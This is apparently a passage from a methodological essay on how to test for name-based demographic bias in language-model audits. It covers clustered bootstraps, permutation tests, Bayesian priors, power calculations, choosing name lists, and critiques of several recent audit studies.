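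Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, tested the wild cluster bootstrap on simulated data with 5 to 30 clusters, and its false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. It also did well with made-up policy changes in real wage data from only six states. Their reanalysis of a health-insurance study with eight clusters gave p-values of 0.043 with the normal distribution, 0.090 with a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, and 0.070 with the wild cluster bootstrap.

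The wage data are an easier case than names, because researchers can observe a state before and after a policy change, but a name never changes groups. MacKinnon and colleagues find that the bootstrap usually becomes too cautious when one group has very few clusters, and with a single cluster it may almost never reject the null hypothesis. Six names also give only 64 patterns of coin flips, and reversing every flip in a pattern leaves the size of t unchanged. Replacing each coin flip with a draw from six values raises the number of patterns to 46,656. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for almost all clustered regressions, but advise checking it against other methods when there are 12 or fewer clusters, or six or fewer in either group. An audit with five names per group meets both conditions.

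Facchini used this bootstrap to test whether GPT-4.1's preferences had changed between September 2025 and September 2026. The audit had 36 founder names, three for each combination of gender and six origins, and made 150 calls per name on each date. Of the nine effects tested, the call-level analysis found that four had changed:

| Effect that changed | p by call | p by name |
|---|---|---|
| French names compared with White American names | below 0.001 | 0.131 |
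| Chinese university compared with US university | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| Elite university compared with non-elite university | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| British university compared with US university | 0.049 | 0.609 |

These p-values include the Holm correction for multiple tests, which multiplies the smallest of nine by nine, the next by eight, and so on. Without it, the by-name p-value for French names would be 0.015. That is some evidence of a change, but much weaker than in the call-level analysis. Facchini considers clustering by name necessary for the origin effects, because each name has one origin, but conservative for the university effects, because every name appears with every university.

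A joint test of all nine changes was still significant when clustered by name (p = 0.005). Such tests tend to give too many false positives when there are few clusters, and the problem gets worse as they combine more effects. A correction that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, which assumes equal-sized clusters with limited dependence inside them, would raise the p-value to about 0.03. The model's overall pattern therefore probably changed, though the audit can't reliably identify which effects changed.

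### Shuffling group labels over names

A permutation test doesn't require a standard error or normally distributed data. The auditor takes the ten name averages, reassigns the group labels in every possible way, keeping all the calls for a name in the same group, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Ten names can be split into two labelled groups of five in 10!/(5!·5!) = 252 ways. In the accountant audit, 54 of them produce a gap of three points or more in either direction, so the p-value is 54/252 = 0.21.

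The number of possible splits limits how small the p-value can be. Even if every name in one group outscores every name in the other, the real assignment and its mirror image both count:

| Names in each group | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

With three names per group, this test can't reach significance at 5%, however large the gap and however many calls the auditor makes. A t-test on the same six averages can, but only because it assumes they follow a bell curve, and six numbers are far too few to check that. Adding a fourth name to one group gives 35 possible assignments of names to groups, with no mirror images, so the p-value can fall to 1/35, or about 0.029.

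Testing several hypotheses makes significance harder to reach. With five names per group, the smallest possible p-value for a single comparison is about 0.008. If an auditor compares seven pairs of groups, the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, to at least about 0.056, so no gap can be significant at the 0.05 level.

The shuffling should also follow the audit's design. If the audit has three men's and three women's names per race, the auditor should shuffle race only within each gender, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 assignments. If she matched the names in pairs, she should swap labels only within pairs. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 assignments and a smallest p of 0.06, so a matched design needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

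As with the t-test, a single unusual name can't produce a significant result by itself. In the earlier example with nine names at 70 and one at 60, every possible split gives a gap of exactly two points, so the p-value is 1.

MacKinnon and colleagues argue that, contrary to common belief, permutation tests are exact only if assignment is random, or at least if the clusters would otherwise have behaved alike. Names are not randomly assigned to groups, so an auditor has to assume that without a group effect the two sets of names would have had the same distribution of scores, including the same spread. Unequal spreads do less harm when both groups have the same number of names. MacKinnon and colleagues also cite Young, who applied permutation tests to 53 published randomised experiments and found that many significant results disappeared, particularly where a few clusters or observations had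 a lot of influence.

Permutation tests on names predate audits of chatbots. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the word embedding association test. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. For each name, the test subtracts the average similarity to a set of unpleasant words from the average similarity to a set of pleasant ones. It then adds up these differences within each of two equal-sized sets of names and compares the totals. The p-value is the share of all equal splits of the pooled names that give a larger gap between the totals, in the predicted direction, than the original sets do.

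Caliskan and colleagues used a by-name permutation test on word embeddings. An embedding gives the same answer every time, so they had no repeated calls to mistake for extra names. They found that European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, including in a test using most of the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment. But they kept the pleasant and unpleasant words fixed, so the p-value does not account for how the result might vary with other words.

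### Shuffling labels within each profile

Another permutation test looks similar but tests a different hypothesis, that names make no difference at all. Suppose the auditor submits each of 200 profiles under all ten names. She then shuffles the group labels among the ten scores separately for each profile, so Emily's score might count towards the White group for one profile and the Black group for the next. The test is valid under this hypothesis because any of a profile's ten scores could equally have come from any name.

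The test can reject that hypothesis because of a single name. With nine names averaging 70, one averaging 60 and a call noise of 5 points, the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.26 points. The real gap of two points is more than seven times that, so the p-value is practically zero. The result shows that the model responds to names, but the auditor would be wrong to report it as a difference between groups.

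Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, used this kind of test on nearly a million résumé summaries from four language models. They used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and compared sets of eight summaries whose résumés differed only in the applicant's name. To test whether summary length depended on the group, they shuffled the group labels within each set 1,000 times. The differences were significant for all four models, although the longest and shortest group averages were only 0.23 to 0.71 tokens apart, in summaries of roughly 85 to 120 tokens. Nghiem and colleagues attributed the significance to the study's size and called the differences negligible.

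Differences between individual names could also explain the gaps between group averages. If the effect of individual names on the length had a standard deviation of only half a token within each group, the highest and lowest of the eight group averages would typically differ by about 0.23 tokens even with no group effect. A test that shuffled the 320 names between groups would account for this variation between names.

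*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that treats each call to the model as a unit. It collects repeated outputs from an original prompt and a changed one, pools them, and shuffles them between the two prompts. This is a sound way to find out whether changing a prompt affects the output. But if the change is from Emily to Keisha, the test has only one name per group.

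### A prior on the name variance

A Bayesian hierarchical model adds outside information about how much names differ. The auditor specifies a *prior*, a distribution of the values she considers plausible for the name variance before seeing the data. The model combines the prior with the scores and returns a *posterior*, the distribution of plausible values for the gap.

The effect of the prior is easiest to calculate when it concerns the variance of the name averages, which includes a little call noise. One convenient kind of prior works like extra data: it consists of a guessed variance s₀² and a weight ν₀, measured in degrees of freedom. With five names per group, the data supply 8 degrees of freedom, and the combined estimate is

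variance = (ν₀·s₀² + 8·s²) / (ν₀ + 8)

In the accountant audit, s² is 10.75, a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If the auditor has no prior information about the gap itself, different priors give these results:

| Guessed standard deviation | Weight of the guess | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No guess | 0 | −1.8 to 7.8 |
| 5 points | 4 | −2.4 to 8.4 |
| 1 point | 4 | −0.8 to 6.8 |
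| 1 point | 20 | 0.5 to 5.5 |

With the last prior, the interval excludes zero on the same data, because the prior's strong assumption that names hardly differ outweighs the evidence of larger differences among the ten names. With 50 names per group and the same spread, that prior would narrow the interval by only about 8%, compared with 47% here.

Auditors more often put a half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve, on the standard deviation between names. This prior has no equally simple formula, but a narrow one can have the same effect. The best source for a prior is an earlier audit of the same model and task with many names. Without such an audit, the auditor should choose a wide prior before seeing the results and report how the interval changes under a narrower prior and a wider one.

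### Choosing a test

| Design or question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more names per group, similar numbers of calls | By-name t-test, checked with a permutation of names | Treats templates as fixed |
| Names matched in pairs | Paired t-test on the gap in each pair | Label swaps need at least six pairs |
| Other attributes vary, such as education | Regression clustered by name, with the wild cluster bootstrap | Unreliable when one group has very few names |
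| Conclusions should cover new templates or profiles too | Mixed model, or two-way clustering | Needs a good number of both names and templates |
| Good earlier evidence on how much names differ | Bayesian hierarchical model | The prior can decide the result |
| Do names affect the output at all? | Permutation within profiles | Says nothing about groups |
| Three names per group | By-name t-test, with every name's average reported | Depends on the bell curve |
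| One name per group | None | Cannot separate the name from the group |

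## How many names to use, and which

No test can make up for a shortage of names. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain why, when the stimuli are a sample and their number is fixed, *power* (the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size) levels off below 100% no matter how many people take part. They first published this result in 2014. Psychologists usually try to make an experiment more sensitive by recruiting more participants, assuming that enough of them will reveal any real effect. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

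### The limit on power

In an audit, calls take the place of participants. With unlimited calls, only the name part of the gap's variance remains, so the standard error is σ_name × √(2/N) for N names per group. Dividing the group effect by this gives the t the auditor can expect:

expected t ≈ (group effect / σ_name) × √(N/2)

If the group effect is as large as the standard deviation between names, an audit with five names per group has an expected t of about 1.6. With 8 degrees of freedom, t has to exceed 2.31 to be significant, and chance differences between the sampled names carry it that far in only 29% of audits. The table gives the power of a by-name t-test at the 5% level with unlimited calls:

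| Names per group | Effect of half a name SD | Effect of one name SD | Effect of two name SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 46% |
| 5 | 11% | 29% | 79% |
| 10 | 19% | 56% | 99% |
| 17 | 29% | 81% | over 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 87% | over 99% |
| 40 | 60% | 99% | over 99% |
| 64 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

Judd and colleagues plot the same limit for a design much like an audit, in which every participant responds to every stimulus but each stimulus belongs to only one condition. They set the true effect at half the total standard deviation of the responses. If stimuli account for 30% of the total variation, the maximum power under their formula is about 20% with four stimuli per condition and about 70% with 16. The other sources of variation affect only how quickly power approaches the maximum.

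For 80% power with a limited number of calls, m, under each name, the auditor needs approximately

names per group ≈ 1 + 15.7 × (σ²_name + σ²_call/m) / (group effect)²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 standard errors are needed for significance and another 0.84 for 80% power. The extra name roughly corrects for having to estimate the variance. In the accountant audit, the name averages had a variance of 10.75, so detecting a real gap of three points would have taken about 20 names per group. With five per group, the power was about 25%.

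Low power also distorts significant results. With five names per group, the gap usually has to exceed about 1.5 name standard deviations to be significant, so most audits that detect a true effect of one standard deviation will exaggerate it.

The formula requires an estimate of the name variance, which an auditor can get from a small pilot, but it will be rough. With ten names per group, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 24% below the estimate to 48% above it. Because the formula squares the standard deviation, the upper end calls for almost four times as many names as the lower end. An auditor who plans for the middle of that range may use too few names, and adding more as a precaution usually costs little.

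### Dividing a budget of calls

Suppose an auditor can afford 1,000 calls per group. The call noise in each group's average depends on the total number of calls, so she loses nothing there by making fewer calls under each name and using more names. With a standard deviation of 1 point between names and 5 points between calls, her options for detecting a one-point gap are:

| Names per group | Calls per name | Standard error | Power |
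|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.67 | 26% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.39 | 71% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.30 | 91% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.26 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.23 | 99% |

With five names, 200 calls per name already bring the power close to its limit of 29%. Spreading the same 1,000 calls over 50 names raises it to 91%. Going beyond 100 names adds little power, because most of the remaining variance comes from call noise.

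The most precise design uses one call per name, but the auditor then couldn't tell whether an unusual result came from the name or from chance, so the plots and leave-one-name-out estimates would be of little use. Ten or twenty calls per name are a reasonable compromise in this example.

Names can also cost something to add, for instance if the auditor surveys people to check how they perceive each one. If a new name costs as much as c calls, the best number of calls per name is

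m = √(c × σ²_call / σ²_name)

With the same variances, this is 5√c. If a name costs as much as 100 calls, it is worth making 50 calls with that name, and if it costs as much as 1,000 calls, only about 160.

When there are several profiles, the auditor can also use different names for different profiles. Judd and colleagues show that an experiment is always more powerful if each participant gets different stimuli, provided that the number of responses per participant and the rest of the design stay the same. In their example, 30 participants each respond 15 times, which requires 15 stimuli if they all share the same set and 450 if each has a separate set. Finding 450 suitable stimuli may be impossible, so they suggest dividing the participants into three blocks of ten as a compromise and giving each block its own 15 stimuli, 45 in all.

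The earlier audit of 40 profiles, with one call for each of ten names, had a standard error of 0.81 points. Splitting the profiles into four blocks, each with its own ten names, lowers this to 0.59 with the same 400 calls. Using ten new names for every profile would lower it to 0.51, but would require 200 names per group. In all three designs, each profile appears under names from both groups, so its overall quality cancels out of the difference between them.

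As a rule of thumb for studies with two kinds of sample, such as names and profiles, Judd and colleagues also recommend enlarging the smaller sample if both contribute similar amounts of variance. Adding ten units to a sample of ten will generally help more than adding ten to a sample of 300. Adding names has a further advantage because names are nested in groups, so differences in their average scores add to the variance of the gap, as does any variation in the effect across names.

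### First names and surnames

Combining first names with surnames seems an easy way to get more names. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) did this in *Monocultural Biases*, an audit in which ten language models each had to choose one of two applicants to interview. They took their names from Kline and colleagues' hiring experiment, which has 19 first names for each combination of race and gender and 26 surnames for each race. This makes 19 × 26 = 494 full names per group. Bone and colleagues argue that, with about 500 unique names per group, an association other than race or gender could explain the results only if it held across a diverse set of names.

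Those 494 names are far from independent, because each first name appears in 26 of them and contributes the same effect every time. Suppose a full name's effect is the sum of a first-name effect, a surname effect and a remainder specific to that combination. If the audit uses all combinations equally often, the names contribute this much variance to a group's average:

σ²_first/19 + σ²_surname/26 + σ²_combination/494

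Only the last part shrinks as if there were 494 names. If first names have a variance of 1 and surnames and combinations each have a variance of 0.25, the three parts sum to about 0.063. A single independent full name would have a variance of 1.5, so the 494 names are equivalent to about 1.5/0.063 ≈ 24 independent ones. Adding more surnames could never bring the variance below 1/19.

If the auditor treated the 494 names as independent, she would get a standard error of about 0.08 points for the gap between two such groups, instead of 0.35. With no group effect and negligible call noise, she would find a significant gap about two-thirds of the time. Averaging the calls for each full name before running a t-test does not prevent this. She needs separate random intercepts for first names and surnames, or standard errors clustered by both. Bone and colleagues cluster by base prompt, which groups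 the demographic variants of one pair of applicants but does not account for names that recur across base prompts. Each language model receives 1,520 prompts for each combination of race and gender, so a first name appears in 80 of them on average.

Shared surnames can still help with some comparisons. In this audit, men and women of the same race have the same surnames, so surname effects cancel in a comparison of genders within a race, as the effects of a shared résumé do. They cancel exactly only if each surname appears equally often with men's and women's names and surnames do not change the size of the gender gap. White and Black applicants have no surnames in common, so surname effects do not cancel in a comparison of races. Pooling men and women for that comparison doubles the number of first names per race to 38 but leaves the number of surnames at 26.

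An auditor could remove surname differences from a racial comparison by giving both groups the same surnames. Hoffstedde and colleagues did something similar when they called every Japanese applicant Sato. In the United States, though, shared surnames may weaken the racial signal, since people infer race partly from surnames. An auditor who uses only one surname also can't tell whether the gap between groups would change with another.

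### Choosing the population

The size of the group effect depends on which population of names the audit is about. An auditor might want to describe all people in a group, all names that clearly signal the group, or the names on a particular list.

Suppose a language model scores distinctively Black names three points lower than all other names, which it treats alike. If a fifth of Black applicants and no White applicants have such names, the average gap between Black and White applicants is only 0.6 points. The three-point gap is the relevant figure for studying how the model responds to a racial signal, and the 0.6-point gap for estimating how much its use of names would affect applicants overall.

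To support a claim about people, an audit should weight each name by how many people have it. An auditor who drew surnames with equal probability would mostly study very rare ones. According to Newsday, the 2020 Census recorded 7.8 million different surnames, but only about 2% of them belonged to 100 or more people.

Weighting reduces precision. Suppose one of ten names has half of the bearers and the other nine share the rest equally. The weighted average then varies as much as an unweighted average of 1/(0.5² + 9 × 0.056²) ≈ 3.6 names. The auditor can avoid unequal weights by drawing names with probability proportional to their number of bearers and counting each draw equally. A very common name may be drawn more than once and should then count each time.

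When the auditor's claim is about a closed list of names, its precision depends on how much of the list she tests. If she draws 50 names at random from a list of 100, the variance due to names is half what it would be if she drew 50 from an unlimited population. If she tests all 100, that variance is zero, and the conclusion applies to those 100 names.

Whichever population the auditor chooses, she may need fewer names if she draws them at random within categories such as decade of birth or social class. If the categories account for 40% of the name variance and the analysis includes them, detecting an effect of one name standard deviation takes about 11 names per group instead of 17. Drawing within categories also protects against an unlucky sample in which most of one group's names sound old-fashioned.

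### Comparing lists of names

Auditors can choose names using administrative records of who has them or surveys of what people think when they read them. The largest national administrative source is the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), which covers 53,615 first names and 156,621 surnames. The 2020 census is the first since 1990 with data on first names (U.S. Census Bureau, *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026). The tables break down both first names and surnames by race and Hispanic origin, so an auditor can calculate what share of the people with a given name belong to each group.

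The files omit names with fewer than 100 bearers, but few people have first names that rare. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) matched the files with about two million voters in North Carolina and Florida. Of the voters whose surnames were in the files, 95% also had a first name in them. The missing names could still matter to an auditor if one group has more of them than another.

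Rosenman and colleagues estimated the racial associations of more than 136,000 first names from voter registration records in six Southern states. Their list covers more rare names than the census files, but the people who have a given name may differ between Georgia and Minnesota. Birth records, which Bertrand and Mullainathan and later Gaddis used, are also regional, but they include the bearer's age and sometimes the mother's education, which census name tables lack.

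Surveys can show what else a name signals. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. The perceived characteristics varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender. *Validated Names Selection*, based on a data set that Crabtree, Kim, Gaddis and colleagues published in 2023, covers 600 names. More than 4,000 respondents judged the race, citizenship, income and education that the names suggested, giving about 74 evaluations per name.

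| Source | Size | Most useful for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Census files | 53,615 first names, 156,621 surnames | Weighting by bearers | Omits names with fewer than 100 bearers |
| Rosenman and colleagues | Over 136,000 first names | Rarer first names | Registered voters in six Southern states |
| State birth records | Varies | Matching names on age and class | Excludes people born elsewhere |
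| Elder and Hayes | 1,000 first names, 21 surnames | Checking many social associations | Full trait ratings for only 336 names |
| *Validated Names Selection* | 600 names | Separating race from class and citizenship | Far fewer names than the records contain |

An auditor can combine the two kinds of source by drawing names from records and using survey ratings to check that the groups are similar in perceived class. But dropping names until the groups match changes the population of names her result covers. If she keeps only Black names that sound middle-class, for example, her result no longer applies to other Black names. Matching on people's ratings also doesn't guarantee that a language model associates the two groups with the same class.

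### Selecting the most distinctive names

Auditors often choose the names that signal a group most strongly. Törnberg (2026) did so systematically in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asking 19 language models to judge the writers of short self-introductions that differed only in the name.

Törnberg took the 1,000 most frequent names in each of the five racial and ethnic categories in Rosenman and colleagues' list. He used an embedding model to measure how similar each name was to phrases describing each group, such as "African American person" and "Black American community". He scored each name's distinctiveness as its similarity to its own group's phrases minus its highest similarity to any other group's. After further screening, he kept the 20 highest-scoring men's names and the 20 highest-scoring women's names for each of five groups,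 200 in total. The list had no Arab category, so he looked for Arab names among those classified as "Other" and applied additional checks.

Törnberg argues against choosing names by frequency alone, because groups share many common names. Distinctive names also make a real reaction easier to detect. Forty names per group is good by the standards of the power table, but a by-name test would still have at most 60% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation across names.

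The most distinctive names are an extreme part of the population, not a representative sample of it. Suppose a penalty grows in proportion to distinctiveness, and distinctiveness is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 1,000 names. The 20 most distinctive names would then show almost twice the average penalty, and adding more top-ranked names would barely change this. The auditor would do better to set a minimum level of distinctiveness and draw at random from all the names that meet it.

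Choosing names with an embedding model is also somewhat circular. Embedding models and the language models under test learn from similar text, so this method favours names that the tested models probably also associate strongly with a group. Such names help test whether these associations affect a model's judgements, but the size of the effect is hard to generalise to ordinary names.

The Black list includes Aretha, Denzel, Chadwick and Harriet, which an embedding model may place close to "African American person" because of Aretha Franklin, Denzel Washington, Chadwick Boseman and Harriet Tubman. If so, the selection favours names with famous bearers, who can distort a name's score. The list also mixes generations, with Bessie, Hattie and Mable next to Shaniqua. The Arab list includes Arlene, Shari and Rajesh, an Indian name. Checking the names against census or birth records, or running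 a survey, would have caught some of these problems.

Choosing names from records does not remove the difficulty, because the most distinctive names can signal a subgroup. About a third of the White surnames that Bone and colleagues used, including Stoltzfus, Yoder, Hershberger and Troyer, are typical of Amish and Mennonite families. Few Black people have these surnames, so they signal race reliably, but a model may also associate them with farming or religion. Several of the Black surnames, such as Pierre and Francois, may suggest Haitian descent.

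Choosing names that resemble each other raises power by lowering the name variance, but it limits the conclusion to similar names. Judd and colleagues give the example of researchers who edit photographs of faces to remove facial hair and other peculiarities. Their results are more precise but apply only to faces without those features.

Once a list of names becomes standard, its peculiarities can spread through the literature. Gaddis counted 89 correspondence audits since 1970 that used names to signal race, 72 of them since 2010. Bone and colleagues used all 36 first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment in their audit, having taken them from Kline and colleagues. They also used Maurice, a name that Bertrand and Mullainathan had rejected.

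*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that researchers who repeat an experiment use new stimuli, and often more of them, because the original ones may have produced the result. They can also keep the original stimuli, add new ones and compare the two sets. Its cautionary example is the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take riskier decisions than individuals. Almost all the research on it used a single set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

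## How language-model audits treat names, and what they find

An audit's conclusion can depend on what its analysis counts as an independent observation. In Facchini's audit of start-up founders, four effects had changed significantly when each call counted as an observation, but none had when each name did. Most audits report only one kind of analysis, so readers have to check the methods section to see which one it was, then work out whether the result would hold with names as the unit.

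Six recent audits show how much practice varies. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (*What's in a Name?*, 2025) asked language models for advice about named people, such as how much to offer one of them for a used bicycle. Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026) had 14 models decide which job applicants to call back. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (*Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) had models choose which of two first names better fitted a sentence. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (*AgentFairBench*, 2026) tested decisions about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. Vohra and Ravikiran (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026) reused the AgentFairBench profiles with different names. Young and Matthews (*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, 2026) asked models to rate patients' pain and decide whether to give them opioids.

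| Audit | Names per group | Calls | What the main analysis treats as independent | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | 10 first names per race and gender, one surname per race | 168,000 to GPT-4 | Single answers | Worse outcomes for Black and women's names in most scenarios |
| Gao and colleagues | Drawn from lists of about 38 first names per race | 48,048 per model for race | Pairs of applicants, or job postings | One 2023 model favours White names; nine of 13 later models favour Black names |
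| Bhetwal and colleagues | 500 per decade and gender | 300,000 | Single answers, with a term for the sentence | Preference for women's, older and popular names |
| Morla and colleagues | 5 per race and gender | 7,909 | Scores within a profile | Groups differ in 4 of 34 tests, all in hiring |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 per race and gender | 40,726 | Names, profiles and sets of applications; only the sets in some ranking analyses | None of 36 planned contrasts significant |
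| Young and Matthews | 2 per race and sex, or 10 on a second set of cases | 58,080 in the larger of two studies | Clinical cases | None of 1,386 comparisons significant |

### Counting answers, postings or sentences

Salinas and colleagues combined 40 names with 42 templates and made 100 calls for each combination. They calculated confidence intervals by treating each answer as an observation. In one template, GPT-4's average opening offer for a bicycle was $154 when the seller had a White name, with a 95% interval of about ±$7. But the average was $226 for White men's names and $81 for White women's, so treating 20 White names as the observations would give an interval of more than ±$30.

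Whether the racial gaps hold with names as the unit depends on the name variance. With ten names per group and negligible call noise, a gap has to exceed about 0.94 name standard deviations to be significant. Black men's names averaged $86 in the bicycle template, $140 less than White men's, so that gap would hold unless names within a group had a standard deviation of about $150. Black women's names averaged $61, only $20 less than White women's. A standard deviation of $21 would be enough to make that gap non-significant. (Both gaps vanished when the template gave the bicycle's market value as $500. The model then offered about $394 whatever the race.)

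Salinas and colleagues also plotted the average for each of the 40 names across all the templates except those about sports. Black names generally did worse than White ones, and women's names worse than men's, so the researchers concluded that a few outliers did not cause the disparities. This is the right check for first names, but it can't show whether surnames affected the results, because every White first name was paired with Becker and every Black one with Washington. In Wells and Windschitl's terms, the functional sample size for surnames is one per race, however many first names the auditor adds. The gender comparison doesn't have this problem, because men and women of the same race share a surname.

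Gao and colleagues accounted for repeated job postings but not for repeated names. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real postings. The applicants in a pair differed only in name, one distinctively White and the other distinctively Black. Each model answered "yes" or "no" once per applicant, with its randomness set to zero. The main test compares the number of pairs in which only the White applicant got a callback with the number in which only the Black applicant did. A second analysis resamples whole postings, because the four pairs for one posting may resemble each other. The names came from the lists of Bertrand and Mullainathan and of Kline and colleagues. If all 38 first names per race were used, each appeared in about 630 of a model's 24,024 pairs, and neither analysis accounts for similarities among pairs that share a name.

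GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black applicants significantly, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four had smaller gaps in the same direction.

The paper doesn't break down its results by name, but a reader can calculate how much variance between names would make each gap nonsignificant. With 38 names per race, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between names, which is only a guess, would add about 0.34 points to the standard error of a gap. Five of the ten significant gaps would remain significant, including GPT-3.5-turbo's and the 3.01-point gap in Llama 3.1 8B, but the other five, all 0.7 points or less, would not. Surnames would add some variance too.

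The reversal between GPT-3.5-turbo and the later models is better supported than most of the individual gaps. All the models received names from the same lists, so if a name has a quirk that affects every model equally, it cancels when one model's gap is subtracted from another's. Gao and colleagues interpret the reversal as a change between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the older generation, 2023.

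Bhetwal and colleagues used far more names than the other audits. They drew pairs at random from the 500 most popular American names for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s, and asked each language model which of the two names better filled the blank in sentences like "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday". They tested each pair in all 30 sentences, so the 60,000 answers from each model come from 2,000 pairs. They report a term for the sentence in their mixed-effects model but none for the names, and their results table gives coefficients without standard errors.

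This matters less than it would in a small audit because there are so many pairs. All five models in the table were less likely to choose a man's name. Half of the pairs, 1,000 in all, differed in gender. Even if each of those pairs counted as a single answer, the gender coefficients would be roughly 3 to 10 standard errors from zero. The result for race is much weaker. The abstract reports a preference for White names, but the coefficient is positive in three models and slightly negative in two. The paper also describes its models inconsistently. The abstract mentions six models but the tables list five, and the Llama and Gemma models in the results are larger than those in the description of the experiment.

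### Thirty names and four significant results

Morla and colleagues wrote synthetic profiles of 24 job applicants, 12 borrowers and 12 emergency patients, all without demographic information. For each profile they drew one name from each of six lists of five names, which covered White, Black and Hispanic men and women. They tested three Anthropic models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B under up to five versions of the instructions, such as a request for a direct decision or for a simulated debate between two reviewers. This gave 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instructions.

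They first corrected an error in an earlier draft, which had compared the difference between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores for a profile with the difference between two identical calls. The first was about 2.4 times the second, which they read as evidence of disparity. But six random numbers usually spread further than two. If call noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average difference between highest and lowest is 2.53σ for six calls and 1.13σ for two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if names had no effect on the scores. When they instead compared the spread across the six groups with the spread that noise produces across six calls, the typical ratio was 0.88.

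Their main test shuffles the group labels among the six scores for each profile. After correction for multiple tests, it found differences in four of the 34 combinations, all in hiring: two with Claude Sonnet, one with Claude Fable and one with Llama. The highest and lowest group averages were 1.44 to 2.67 points apart on a 100-point scale, and White men's names had the lowest average in all four.

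Like other tests that shuffle labels within profiles, this one can reject because of individual names. It models a score with a profile effect, a group effect and call noise, but no name effect. Morla and colleagues reduced the problem by giving different profiles different names, but 24 profiles share five names per group, so each name appears in about five profiles. If the model scores the name Geoffrey Schroeder lower, the low scores in all five of its profiles reduce the White men's average, but the shuffling treats them as independent. The test therefore averages name effects as if each group had 24 names instead of five, and understates the variance they add to the group average almost fivefold. If the standard deviation were 1 point between names and 3 points between calls, with two calls per name and profile, the test would reject in about 24% of audits with no group effect.

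Morla and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a name effect from a group effect, because each group's average contains both and five names give only a rough idea of how much names vary. Even if there were no group effect, a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.4 points between names would typically produce a gap between the highest and lowest of six groups as large as those in the four significant results.

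For names alone to explain the group differences, their effects would have to vary 0.36 to 0.69 times as much as repeated calls do. That would have raised the corrected ratio to between 1.06 and 1.22, but it was between 0.79 and 0.99 in the four significant combinations, which is some evidence against name effects that large. The evidence is weak because the method probably overestimates the noise. In 11 combinations, the ratio was reliably below 1, although six different names should not produce less variation than six calls under the same name.

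The leave-one-name-out check also doesn't show whether the low average for White men depends on one name. Dropping each of the 30 names in turn changed the average spread among a profile's six scores by at most 3.29 points, with Allison Schroeder having the most influence. That spread doesn't measure the gap between two groups. The figure also comes from Claude Haiku, which had no significant results.

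In a more informative check, Morla and colleagues recalculated the four significant results without the two names that had the surname Schroeder, because human raters had found Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest of the 30 names to pronounce. The direction stayed the same in three of the results, and the effect grew in two. The direction of the fourth depended on the two removed names.

The four models largely agreed with one another. Morla and colleagues split the hiring profiles into the original 12 and 12 that they had added later, and ranked the six groups for each model in each half. White men's names came last in seven of the eight rankings and second to last in the other. If the eight rankings were independent, the p-value would be 0.00002, but Morla and colleagues reject that figure because all four models saw the same profiles and the same names. A name's quirks can carry over between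 models, so testing more models doesn't make up for having only five White men's names.

The reported p-value of 0.028 is the chance that a particular group comes last in both halves of the profiles, 1/6 × 1/6, if the halves are independent. But both halves use the same 30 names. If name effects carry over from one profile to another, as expected, a group with five low-scoring names will come last in both. A claim about White men's names in general therefore rests on a single draw of names, in which a given group has a one in six chance of coming last.

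Morla and colleagues have released every decision, so an auditor could test the results by name. She could subtract each profile's average from its scores, average what remains for each name, and see how often five names chosen at random from the 30 score as low as the five White men's names. There are 142,506 ways to choose five names, so the test could produce a small p-value. But she would have to multiply that p-value by six, because nobody had predicted which of the six groups would come last.

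### The same profiles with new names

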